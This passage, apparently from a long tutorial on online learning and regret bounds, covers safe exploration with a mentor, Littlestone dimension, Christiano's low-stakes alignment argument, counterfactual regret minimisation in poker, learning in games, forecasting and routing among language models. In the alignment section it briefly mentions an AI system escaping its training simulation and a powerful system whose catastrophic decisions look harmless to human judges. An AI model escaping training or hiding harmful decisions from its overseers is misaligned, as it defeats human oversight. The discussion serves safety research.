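In general, the learner starts by giving each candidate equal probability. From time to time it draws a candidate at random according to the current probabilities and follows the policy that would be best if that candidate were true. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining candidate. If so, the action is safe whichever of them is true, and the learner takes it. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. After each round it updates the probabilities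 and discards candidates that have become very unlikely, with a small risk of discarding the true one.

The learner doesn't have to delegate often, because each delegation gives it, on average, some minimum amount of information about which of the N candidates is true. It needs only ln N nats in total to identify the true one.

Kosoy discounts future rewards by a factor γ per round, so the learner plans for about T = 1/(1 − γ) rounds. The theorem gives regret of order $T^{3/4}$ and a number of delegations of order $T^{1/4}$. For T = 10,000 these are 1,000 and 10, ignoring constants. The learner can also do much better than its advisor. For example, if no action is a trap, an advisor who acts at random is sane, and always delegating to it would give regret proportional to T.

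The bound grows like $N^{3/2}$ in the number of candidates $N$, instead of $\ln N$, so with 1,000 candidates it is uninformative until about $10^{18}$ rounds. It also requires that the environment have finitely many states and that the learner know how far ahead it is planning.

The premise about the advisor is strong. Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, calls a similar requirement unrealistic for real people. The requirement also makes the model unsuitable for studying how AI could prevent catastrophes, because it assumes that the advisor can already avoid all of them.

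### Why a good average is not enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell measure performance by the chance of getting through the whole game without a catastrophe. In round t the learner sees an input $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who shows what the mentor's policy π would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of avoiding it throughout, so they define regret as

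$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^T \mu_t(x_t,\pi(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^T \mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

They want this difference to shrink to zero as T grows, which is much harder than shrinking the average regret per round. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the learner's payoffs fall short of the mentor's by 0.01 in each of 10,000 rounds. The shortfalls add up to 100, or √T, which would be an excellent result for Hedge. But the learner's chance of surviving every round is $0.99^{10{,}000}$, or about $10^{-44}$.

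The learner never sees the payoffs, because in reality people observe only whether a catastrophe happened. It can learn from the mentor's answers because similar inputs call for similar actions, which Plaut and colleagues call "local generalization". If the learner copies on input x what the mentor did on another input x′, its payoff on x differs from the mentor's payoff on x by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

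Plaut and colleagues prove that this is still not enough if the number of questions grows more slowly than T. In the worst case, expected regret approaches 1, which means the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

For example, suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, there are two actions, L = 1 and T = 1,000,000. The adversary divides the interval into 10,000 equal sections and flips a coin in each to decide which action is safe. The other action's probability of causing a catastrophe rises from zero at the edges of the section to 1/20,000 in the middle. A learner that asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. Elsewhere it has to guess, so it is wrong in at least 45% of all rounds. Each wrong action causes a catastrophe with probability 1/40,000 on average, so the learner's chance of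 avoiding catastrophe is at most about 1 in 77,000.

The adversary has to choose the number of sections carefully. With fewer sections than questions, the learner could ask about each one. With a million sections, wrong actions would be so close to harmless that a learner who guessed every time would have about an 88% chance of surviving.

### Littlestone dimension

In this example, the mentor's policy could be any of $2^{10{,}000}$ patterns. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is easy to learn. They measure how easy a class is to learn by its Littlestone dimension, which Nick Littlestone introduced in 1988 for classes of yes-or-no policies.

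An adversary's branching plan of length d starts with one input, and the correct answer to each input determines which input comes next. The plan has $2^d$ branches, one for each sequence of d binary answers. The class "shatters" the plan if, for every branch, some policy in the class gives exactly the answers on that branch. The Littlestone dimension is the largest d for which the class shatters some plan of length d. If there is no largest d, the dimension is infinite.

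Any two branches separate at some input, where one requires a yes and the other a no, so no policy can match both. A class that shatters a plan of length d must therefore contain at least $2^d$ policies, so a class of N policies has a Littlestone dimension of at most $\log_2 N$. For 1,000 policies, the dimension is at most 9.

An adversary that follows a shattered plan can declare each of a deterministic learner's answers wrong, which forces d mistakes while one policy in the class stays perfect. If some policy is perfect, the learner can guarantee at most d mistakes. For each input, it splits the policies with no mistakes so far into those that answer yes and those that answer no, and it gives the answer of the group with the higher Littlestone dimension. If this answer is wrong, the remaining policies have a lower dimension than before. Otherwise both groups would have had the old dimension,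 and joining a shattered plan for each under the current input would have given a shattered plan one step longer than that dimension allows.

This learner's guarantee is never worse than that of the halving algorithm (Section 2), and is sometimes much better. Suppose each of the 1,000 rules marks requests from one particular customer as urgent and all others as not urgent. Once the adversary labels a request urgent, only one rule is left, so the dimension is 1. But if each rule marks a request as urgent when it is longer than a threshold number of words, with a different threshold for each rule, the adversary can keep choosing a length in the middle of the remaining range, and the dimension is 9. If the threshold could be any real number, the dimension would be infinite.

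The VC dimension, a more common measure, is defined the same way, except that every branch of the plan must use the same inputs in the same order. For thresholds it is only 1, however many thresholds there are.

### Asking about unfamiliar cases

The algorithm of Plaut, Zhu and Russell combines Hedge with a test for unfamiliar inputs:

1. In a small random share of rounds, the learner asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
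2. In other rounds, it draws a policy as Hedge does and works out the action that this policy recommends.
3. It finds the most similar earlier input for which it asked because the input was unfamiliar and the mentor took that same action. If this input is too far away, or there is none, the learner asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the action.

The random questions limit the number of mistakes, because Hedge soon favours policies that agree with the mentor. The similarity test limits the harm from each mistake, because the mentor has taken the same action on a nearby input. If each input is one number and T is a million, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner makes on the order of 100 mistakes and each adds about 0.0001 to the probability of a catastrophe, for a total of about 0.01.

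The theorem requires the mentor's policy class to have a finite Littlestone dimension d. A finite VC dimension is enough if the adversary can't concentrate the inputs too much. If each input consists of n numbers, the expected regret is of order $dL\,T^{-1/(2n+1)}\ln T$, and the number of questions grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, apart from a logarithm and other factors. The table gives these powers of T for T = 1,000,000 rounds.

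| Numbers per input | Added probability of catastrophe | Questions | Increase in T that halves the added probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 8 times |
| 2 | 0.06 | 250,000 | 32 times |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 | 2 million times |

When each input consists of ten numbers, the guarantee is nearly useless at any realistic horizon. It is also relative to the mentor. If the mentor is bound to cause a catastrophe eventually, both products approach zero, so low regret doesn't show that the learner is safe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no safe mentor, it may be better not to build it.

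A learner can avoid catastrophe and still earn little reward. The 2024 paper left open whether a learner could earn nearly as much as its mentor when some actions are irreversible, while asking it for help less and less often. The 2025 follow-up by Plaut and colleagues proves that it can, even with infinitely many states. The learner and the mentor start from the same state and then each follow their own actions, so a learner that falls into a trap is still compared with the mentor's reward, even if it does as well as possible from there.

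The proof relies on the learner never seeing the payoffs. A single run therefore satisfies the safety bound for every payoff function that fits the premises, including functions built from the probabilities of moving between states. As a result, the learner ends up in much the same situations as the mentor would have.

The regret grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, so with ten numbers per input ($n = 10$), halving the regret per round takes about four million times as many rounds. Unlike Kosoy's learner, this one is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as its mentor, so the guarantee is weak if the mentor is safe but mediocre.

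### The debate in AI alignment

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, disagree about how useful online guarantees are. Paul Christiano gives the main argument for them in the post *Low stakes alignment*. An AI system trained on past inputs may fail when the inputs change, but it adapts if its developers keep retraining it on the cases that arise. A regret bound limits the total extra loss while it adapts, without assuming that the future resembles the past.

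Christiano calls a situation "low-stakes" if any small number of decisions matters very little. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected total value if the system outputs y in round t and behaves as intended in every later round. Let ρ be the most that one output can change this value, and let k be the number of rounds before developers can train on a decision. The goal is to come within order $\rho k\sqrt T$ of a system that always behaves as intended.

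The case k = 1 shows why a regret bound would be enough. If one system behaves as intended from round t on and another does so only from round t + 1, their expected values differ by $U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)$, where $y_t^*$ is the intended output and $y_t$ the actual one. Adding these differences over all rounds gives the total shortfall, which is also the regret of an online learner whose loss can vary by at most ρ in each round.

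This argument allows for traps, because $U_t$ includes the effects of a decision on later rounds, but traps can make ρ enormous. In the example with two record systems, the first decision changes the total by T, and the bound, of order $T\sqrt T$, is useless because it exceeds the largest possible loss. If ρ is 1 and retraining takes 100 rounds, the bound falls to a tenth of the largest possible loss after a million rounds. If ρ is 1,000, meaning that one decision can do a thousand times as much damage as a typical one, the bound takes a trillion rounds to fall to the same fraction.

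The argument also needs an objective that measures $U_t$ correctly, and Christiano considers finding one the main difficulty. Standard training methods have a proven regret bound only for convex losses, and neural network losses aren't convex. Christiano expects a similar bound to hold in practice, because a training method that misses the best settings handicaps systems of every kind.

One objection is that low regret means little if every policy in the class is bad (Section 1), and a class may contain no safe policy. Christiano accepts that a regret bound needs a separate argument that some learnable model does the task well. He hopes to break tasks into pieces that are "not too hard" for a system capable enough to have a large effect on the world. The argument then depends on the pieces being easy enough for such a system, which nobody has proved.

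A learner may also have low regret in every environment on its list and still fail badly in a simple environment that isn't on it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example that carries over to the help desk. Suppose the learner considers only environments where customers' reactions are independent from one request to the next. It uses the worst team as long as complaints and thanks strictly alternate, and switches permanently to the best team when the pattern breaks. In every environment on its list, the pattern breaks after about two requests on average, so its regret is tiny. If the reactions always alternate, it uses the worst team forever.

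Kosoy's research programme addresses this by letting each candidate model be incomplete. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study models that give a set of possible outcome distributions for each decision, from which an adversary may choose. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, identify one class of these problems in which a learner can get regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, in polynomial time. They also prove that several slightly more general classes are NP-hard, which makes efficient algorithms for them very unlikely.

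Another objection is that a regret bound doesn't limit when mistakes happen. If a system has made 1,000 fewer mistakes than its bound allows, it could get the next 1,000 answers wrong without violating the bound. Christiano replies that good average performance is enough for work that people can repeat. For example, if a system that tests another for dangerous behaviour can fail at most 1,000 times, running it 1,001 times gives at least one good test. This reply doesn't cover decisions in deployment that people can't repeat, or cases where human feedback arrives too slowly to correct a fast system.

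For those decisions, *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) proposes a different benchmark, the best policy in the class that never makes a catastrophic decision. A judge can decide whether any imagined sequence of observations and actions is catastrophic, so the learner can practise before it acts in the world. Its trainers search for an environment in which it would cause a catastrophe, penalise it, and repeat until they find none. The number of penalties is limited, but an exhaustive search takes exponential time. Christiano suggests training an adversary to find the bad cases instead, but doesn't think this can work on its own. The practice phase also has to be harmless, and *Online Learning 2* notes that it would not be if the AI system could escape its training simulation.

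The proposal assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. A commenter on the post objects that no such policy exists if the judge looks only at outcomes, because there is always an environment that produces a catastrophe regardless of what the learner does. Christiano's definition partly avoids this problem, because a case should count only if the learner made a catastrophically bad decision on plausible observations. But the judge then has to recognise bad decisions, and a powerful system's worst ones might look harmless to a person. Christiano answers that the judge should be a team of people and AI systems more capable than the system in training.

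## Uses in games, forecasting, recommendation and model routing

The help desk is an invented example. Real uses differ widely in their policies, losses and feedback, and the theorems fit some much better than others. They fit best when a computer plays a game against itself, because it can calculate the loss of every action and start over after any mistake.

### Low regret leads to equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, let $A_{ij}$ be the amount player 1 wins from player 2 when they take actions $i$ and $j$ respectively. A strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. With strategies $x$ and $y$, player 1 wins $x^\top A y$ on average. The pair is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and it is within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium if neither can gain more than $\varepsilon$ that way.

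Suppose the players use strategies $x_t$ and $y_t$ in round t, and each has regret of at most R after T rounds. Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be their average strategies. A fixed strategy x would have won $\sum_t x^\top A y_t = T\,x^\top A\bar y$ against player 2's whole record, so player 1's regret bound is

$$T\max_x x^\top A\bar y - \sum_t x_t^\top A y_t \le R.$$

In the same way, player 2's regret bound is

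$$\sum_t x_t^\top A y_t - T\min_y \bar x^\top A y \le R.$$

When we add these, the amounts that actually changed hands cancel:

$$\max_x x^\top A\bar y - \min_y \bar x^\top A y \le \frac{2R}{T}.$$

The payoff $\bar x^\top A\bar y$ lies between the two terms on the left, so neither player can gain more than 2R/T by switching from their average strategy. If Hedge plays both sides of a game with 1,000 actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, each side's regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 186, so neither can gain more than about 0.037 by switching.

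The proof does not cover the strategies in the last round. Multiplicative weights can cycle forever in a zero-sum game, as Dagan, Eisen and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*.

Ordinary regret ignores how an opponent reacts (Section 8), but this is harmless here because the aim is to find a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and the simulated opponent doesn't need to cooperate. The computer also uses exact expected payoffs, so there is no gap between pseudo-regret and actual regret (Section 1).

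### Poker

In heads-up limit Texas hold'em, two players hold private cards and bet in fixed amounts. A policy names an action for every situation a player can tell apart, and the game has about 3.19 × 10^14 such situations. Even a toy version of poker with 288 situations has more than 10^86 policies, so Hedge can't store a weight for each one.

Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, avoid listing every plan by giving each situation its own small learner. Their method, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), keeps a running total for each action in each situation. Each round, it adds how much better the player would have done by always taking that action there instead of following the current strategy. It weights this amount by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to the situation if the player tries to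 reach it. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that the player's regret over whole plans is at most the sum, over all situations, of the largest total in each, with negative totals counted as zero. Each learner can therefore reduce its regret independently.

The small learners use regret matching instead of exponential weights. When some actions have positive totals, each learner chooses only among those actions, with probabilities proportional to their totals. If the totals for raising, calling and folding are 30, 10 and −20, the learner raises with probability 3/4 and calls with probability 1/4. If no total is positive, it picks an action at random. Regret matching has no learning rate to tune.

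With S situations, K actions and payoffs that span a range of Δ, the average regret is at most $\Delta S\sqrt K/\sqrt T$. This bound is very loose. Zinkevich and colleagues solved a simplified poker game with 57 million situations that treated similar hands as identical. After 2 billion rounds, the bound was still more than a thousand times the range of payoffs, though the paper mentions a much tighter bound for poker. But the best possible opponent within the simplified game could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, while a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths.

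A program that is almost perfect in a simplified game can still be easy to exploit in the real one. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, found that the best possible opponent would win 298 thousandths of a big blind per hand from the University of Alberta's 2007 program, which used a variant of CFR. That program lost only about 27 thousandths per hand to Cepheus, their own nearly perfect program, so matches between programs had not revealed most of its weakness.

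Cepheus plays the full game, and its developers computed its strategy with CFR+. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) lists three changes that turn CFR into CFR+:

- CFR+ resets negative totals to zero after each round. If an action has a total of −500 and then starts to gain 10 per round, CFR ignores it for 50 rounds, while CFR+ picks it in the next round.
- The two players update in turn instead of at the same time.
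- Later strategies count for more in the average.

The computation took 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores and ran for 1,579 rounds. The best possible opponent can win only 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand from the resulting strategy. A person who played perfectly against it for 12 hours a day for 70 years could not be 95% sure of being ahead. On a website where people could play against it, Cepheus won 87 thousandths of a big blind per hand from the top fifth of regular players, more than the 50 that a professional hopes to win from a weaker opponent.

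The theorem covers average strategies, but Bowling and colleagues released the final strategy from their computation because the average was easier to exploit. Their claim that the game is essentially solved doesn't depend on the theorem, because they calculated how much the best possible counter-strategy wins against the strategy they released.

Later programs beat professionals at no-limit poker, in which players may bet any amount. According to *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018), Libratus used CFR+ to solve the final stages of hands, and DeepStack used a blend of CFR and CFR+. The same paper shows that CFR+ does relatively badly when some actions are very bad mistakes, and presents a variant that beat CFR+ in every game tested. Regret minimisation has had less success outside poker. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement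 Learning* (2026) lists strong programs for Dota 2, StarCraft and Stratego that all learned by other forms of self-play.

### Taking turns

CFR+ converges much faster in practice than its theoretical bound guarantees, and this may be partly because players take turns updating their strategies. Each strategy then faces the opponent's strategies from just before and just after it. *Minimax Alternating Regret for the Experts Problem and Online Convex Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) therefore studies alternating regret, which evaluates each round's losses on both the distribution the learner had already chosen and the next one, which it picks after seeing those losses.

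The smallest alternating regret that a learner can guarantee against arbitrary losses is of order ln N, however long the game lasts. Zhang proves the lower bound with an adversary that repeatedly picks a random half of the remaining policies, gives that half a loss of −1 and gives all the others a loss of 1. The learner can't know which half the adversary will pick, so on average at least half of its probability is on policies with a loss of 1, which adds at least 1 to its alternating regret in every round. With 1,000 policies, the adversary can do this nine times.

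Hedge achieves this order if it corrects its probabilities using each policy's latest loss and the square of that loss. If both players of a zero-sum game use this version and take turns, their average strategies come within order (ln N)/T of equilibrium.

This result doesn't explain why CFR+, which uses regret matching, is so fast. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) notes that the known guarantee for the alternating form of CFR+'s update rule was only of order $1/\sqrt T$, and outlines a way to prove a rate of $1/T$.

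### Algorithms that play each other

Players who move at the same time can also learn faster than the $\sqrt T$ bounds suggest. If all players change their strategies gradually, each player's latest losses are a good forecast of its next ones. Optimistic Hedge therefore counts the latest losses twice, giving policy π a probability proportional to

$$e^{-\eta\left(S_{t-1}(\pi) + \ell_{t-1}(\pi)\right)}.$$

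Dagan and colleagues use the inequality

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{2\eta}{3}D - \frac{\eta}{3}V$$

for a player with K actions and a small η. V adds up the variance of the losses across the player's actions, and D adds up the variance of their changes from one round to the next. If losses change so slowly that D is at most half of V, regret never exceeds (ln K)/η.

*Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (Tsuchiya, 2026) reports that in a zero-sum game where the players have K₁ and K₂ actions, each player's regret is at most of order ln(K₁K₂). Ignoring constants, with 1,000 actions each, the players' average strategies would be within 0.003 of equilibrium after 10,000 rounds, compared with 0.037 for Hedge. Tsuchiya also proves that no deterministic learning algorithms can improve on this order when the players have equally many actions. The proof builds the payoff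 table while the players learn. Each round, it adds a term that leaves the payoffs they have seen unchanged but raises their total regret by at least 1/3. Each added term uses up about half of the suitable actions, so with 1,000 actions each, the construction lasts for seven rounds and forces a total regret of at least 2.3.

In games with more than two players, or where one player's gain is not the other's loss, low regret does not guarantee a Nash equilibrium. The record of joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player could gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. This can still be a bad outcome, such as mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma (Section 8).

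The table shows how the regret bound for each player fell in games where all n players use the same algorithm and have K actions each. It omits constants.

| Algorithm | Year of the result | Regret of each player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic Hedge | 2015 | $\sqrt n\,\ln K\;T^{1/4}$ |
| Optimistic Hedge | 2021 | $n\ln K\,(\ln T)^4$ |
| ECHO-OFTRL | August 2026 | $n^{21}(\ln K)^4$ |
| HOOD | 2026 | $n^3(\ln K)^2$ |
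| Optimistic Hedge | September 2026 | $\sqrt n\,\ln K\,\ln T$ |
| MORM | September 2026 | $\sqrt n\,\ln K$ |
| CAOH | November 2026 | $\sqrt n\,\ln K$ |

Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) introduced ECHO-OFTRL in *Constant Individual Regret in General Games*. ECHO-OFTRL and HOOD were the first algorithms with regret bounds that don't grow with T. Both use more than the latest losses to predict the next ones. The bound for ECHO-OFTRL is in the billions even for two players with 1,000 actions, although Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar did not try to make it small. The logarithmic bound for Optimistic Hedge comes from *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026).

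Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, returned to using only the latest losses. Their algorithm, MORM, is a form of regret matching that multiplies each action's weight by a factor based on how well the action did in the last round. If all players use it, each has regret of at most $96\sqrt n\,(2+\ln K)$. For two players with 1,000 actions each, this bound is about 1,210, which is better than Hedge's bound of $\sqrt{T\ln K/2}$ only in games longer than about 420,000 rounds.

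MORM can also limit its regret against opponents that use a different algorithm. It lowers its learning rate if the losses stop looking like those of self-play, which adds at most $21\sqrt{T(2+\ln K)}$ to the regret bound. Over 10,000 rounds with 1,000 actions, the total bound is about 7,500, compared with 186 for Hedge.

Whether plain Optimistic Hedge with a fixed learning rate can match these bounds depends on the number of players. *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) proves that its regret can stay bounded as T grows, but the proof doesn't show how the bound depends on the size of the game. Dagan and colleagues show that with two players, a learning rate proportional to 1/K gives regret of order K ln K at every horizon. They also show that with three players and large K, the same learning rate can give some player regret that grows in proportion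 to T. For any small fixed learning rate, there are three-player games in which some player's regret is exponential in K.

Optimism, which counts the latest losses twice, increases regret in these games. If a player's losses oscillate slightly, it lowers regret when a full cycle takes more than six rounds and raises it when the cycle is shorter, because the latest losses then predict the next ones poorly. The two-player proof works because one player's losses change only when the other's strategy changes, and each player's movements limit the other's. In the three-player construction, two players fall into a four-round cycle. The third player's losses depend on their strategies, but its own strategy doesn't affect them, so it cannot slow the cycle.

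*Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha and Luo, 2026) avoids this with an algorithm called CAOH, which changes the learning rate during play. It lowers a player's rate when the player's regret is far above or far below zero, so even a player who is doing unusually well learns more slowly. The regret it tracks compares the player with a smoothed mixture of actions rather than the single best one. If it tracked ordinary regret instead, its regret could grow in proportion to T. The proven regret bound is $5120\sqrt n\ln K$, or about 50,000 for two players with 1,000 actions each, which is worse than Hedge's until about 720 million rounds. In the paper's simulations, the regret of fixed-rate Optimistic Hedge grew exponentially with the number of players and the number of actions, while CAOH's stayed far lower.

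All these bounds assume that every player uses the same algorithm and sees the exact expected loss of each of its actions. Both assumptions hold when a computer simulates the whole game, but neither holds when a company sets prices against real competitors.

### Boosting

AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire introduced in the same 1997 paper as Hedge, combines many weak classification rules into a strong one by running Hedge over the m training examples, treating each example as a policy. In each round, a separate program finds a rule whose accuracy, weighted by the examples' current probabilities, is at least 1/2 + γ. An example has loss 1 if the rule gets it right and 0 if not, so the weight shifts towards examples that the rules get wrong. Hedge's expected loss is therefore at least 1/2 + γ in every round, and its total over T rounds is at most $\sqrt{T\ln m/2}$ above that of the example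 with the lowest loss. So the rules are right on every example at least $(1/2+\gamma)T - \sqrt{T\ln m/2}$ times. Once T exceeds $\ln m/(2\gamma^2)$, this is more than half of the rounds, and a majority vote of the rules classifies the whole training set correctly. With 1,000 examples and γ = 0.1, that takes 346 rounds. The losses depend on Hedge's weights, which its proof allows (Section 3). AdaBoost also adjusts the learning rate to each rule's error, so it doesn't need to know γ, and it gives more accurate rules more votes. This argument doesn't show that the vote will be right on new examples.

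### Combining forecasts

Forecasting also fits the theory well. An electricity supplier may have 20 forecasts of tomorrow's demand from different statistical models. Each model is a policy, and the loss is its squared error. Feedback is full because the supplier can score every forecast once it knows the actual demand. The forecasts have little effect on how much electricity people use, so each model's loss would be nearly the same whichever forecast the supplier used. The supplier can average the forecasts instead of picking one at random.

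Squared error is mixable (Section 6), so the regret bound doesn't grow with T. If demand is always between 40 and 60 gigawatts, the bound is (ln 20)/0.005, or about 600 squared gigawatts in total. Spread over the 8,760 hours of a year, that is about 0.07 per hour. If the best forecaster's root-mean-square error is 1 gigawatt, the combined forecast's is at most about 1.03 gigawatts.

A supplier that forecasts all 24 hours of the next day at midnight doesn't see the result of one hour before forecasting the next. It can run a separate copy of the algorithm for each hour, but the total bound is then 24 times as large, and the guaranteed error rises to about 1.6 gigawatts. In return, the supplier competes with the best forecaster for each hour, which may be a much better benchmark if some models forecast better at night and others during the evening peak.

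The plain average of the forecasts is often hard to beat because errors in opposite directions cancel. The supplier can add that average to the list as a twenty-first forecaster. This raises the bound from about 600 to 610 and guarantees that the combined forecast will also do nearly as well as the plain average.

### Recommendation

A shop's website that recommends products gets only bandit feedback. Many such sites use embedding models, which turn queries and products into lists of numbers and recommend the products whose numbers best match the query's. Alibaba and Meta use several of these models at once, according to *Policy Regret for Embedding Model Routing* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2026). A site with several models has to choose one for each query.

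Dai and colleagues compared two embedding models on a set of Amazon products, using a language model to judge which products were good matches. Each model found good matches that the other missed, and neither was better overall. They argue that regret against the best single model is therefore the wrong measure.

Suppose half of 10,000 queries are product descriptions and half are questions. Model A succeeds on 90% of descriptions and 50% of questions, and model B does the reverse. Each model alone fails on 3,000 queries, while sending each query to the better model for its type would fail on only 1,000. A learner can therefore have no regret against the best single model and still make 2,000 avoidable mistakes.

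At the other extreme, the site could compete with every possible rule for assigning queries to models. Dai and colleagues call this intractable because there are far too many rules to learn from one response per query. They choose a class in between, in which each model m gets a score $q^\top W_m q$, where q is the list of numbers representing the query and $W_m$ is a table of weights. The policy picks model m with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The score is quadratic because a model's expected reward is approximately quadratic in q if both the models' recommendations and the true rewards depend on how well a query matches a product.

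Their algorithm adjusts the weight tables after each response. Its regret is of order $s\sqrt{MT}$, up to logarithms, for M models, where s measures the complexity of the embedding models. A standard method has the length of q in place of s. With ten models, a million queries, s = 10 and 384 numbers per query, the orders are about 32,000 and 1.2 million, and only the smaller one is informative. The bound is on a linear approximation to the regret, because the exact problem isn't convex. (Dai and colleagues use "policy regret" for regret against a class of policies, without the reactions that Section 8 includes.)

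The argument applies only to lists of constant policies, since Exp4 can also compete with rules that depend on the query. Exp4 can't be used here with each embedding model as a policy and each product as an action, because it needs every model's recommendation for every query and the site runs only the model it chose.

### Choosing an AI model for each request

Routing requests among ten AI language models has the same structure as the help desk problem, with models in place of teams. A policy is a rule that sends each request to a model, and the loss can combine the quality of the answer with the price of producing it. The feedback usually covers only the chosen model. If the losses lie between 0 and 1, Exp4's regret bound of 1,175 for 1,000 policies and 10,000 requests still applies, even if developers update the models along the way.

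*Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) uses RouterBench, a collection of prompts with answers from 11 language models, and finds that no model gives the best answer more than a third of the time. The model with the best answer to a prompt scores 1 and the others score 0, so even the best single model earns at most about 3,300 points on 10,000 prompts. This scoring exaggerates the differences between models, since an answer almost as good as the best one also scores 0.

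Judging answers can be expensive. If the learner gets full feedback on only m of T requests, exponential weights has regret of order $T\sqrt{\ln K/m}$ against the best of K models. With 11 models and 10,000 requests, that is about 490 if 1,000 requests are judged and about 155 if all are. The 2026 paper's algorithms, which take the prompt into account, have regret that depends on T and m in a similar way.

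*OrcaRouter* (2026) describes a router intended for production. Its developers first train a policy offline on requests where they know how well every model did, using a reward that combines answer quality, cost and other penalties. Once deployed, the router can either keep learning from the responses of the models it picks or stay frozen. A frozen router can't adjust when a model gets better or worse, so its regret may grow in proportion to T, and the guarantees of Exp4 don't apply to it.

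According to Dai and colleagues, most earlier routing papers borrow ideas from contextual bandits without their guarantees, and the embedding-model version of the problem is among those that lack a rigorous treatment. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) is an exception for language models. It combines a learner that relies on bandit feedback with one that gets additional information, and derives a regret bound for the combination from the bounds of the two learners.

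### Models that are still learning

The models on the list may improve with training, so their losses may depend on which ones the learner trains. Suppose that model B fails on 25% of requests, while model A fails on 40% now but would fail on 10% after training. A learner that always uses and trains the model with the better record keeps choosing B. It leaves 2,500 of 10,000 requests unresolved, yet it has no ordinary regret, because A's recorded losses come from the untrained version. This resembles the reacting environments of Section 8.

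Latypov, Suvorikova and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Self-Learning Experts under Per-Round Budget Constraints*, compare the learner instead with the best loss that any of the K models could reach after training. In each round the learner can afford to train at most M models, and it uses one model's answer. Their algorithm, M-LCB, keeps a lower and an upper limit on how well each model may do:

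1. The lower limit is the model's average loss so far minus the most that it could still improve through training. The learner trains the M models with the lowest lower limits, so a promising model gets data even if its record is poor.
2. The upper limit is the average loss plus a margin for bad luck. Of the M models in training, the learner uses the one with the lowest upper limit.
3. The learner uses an average of that model's past decisions, or a random one of them, because the latest version of a model can be worse than its record.

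If each model's own regret after t rounds of training is of order $t^\alpha$, the total regret is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{KT}{M}} + \Big(\frac KM\Big)^{1-\alpha}T^\alpha,$$

apart from logarithms, and Latypov and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. With ten models, 10,000 rounds and α = 1/2, this is about 630 if the learner can train one model per round and about 280 if it can train five.

The method needs the loss of every model in training, including those whose answers the learner didn't use. Latypov and colleagues point out that many recommendation services already collect similar data by having every candidate model score each request in the background. The theorem also assumes i.i.d. losses and a known limit on how slowly each model learns. Developers can state such a limit for simple models with convex losses, but not for a large neural network.
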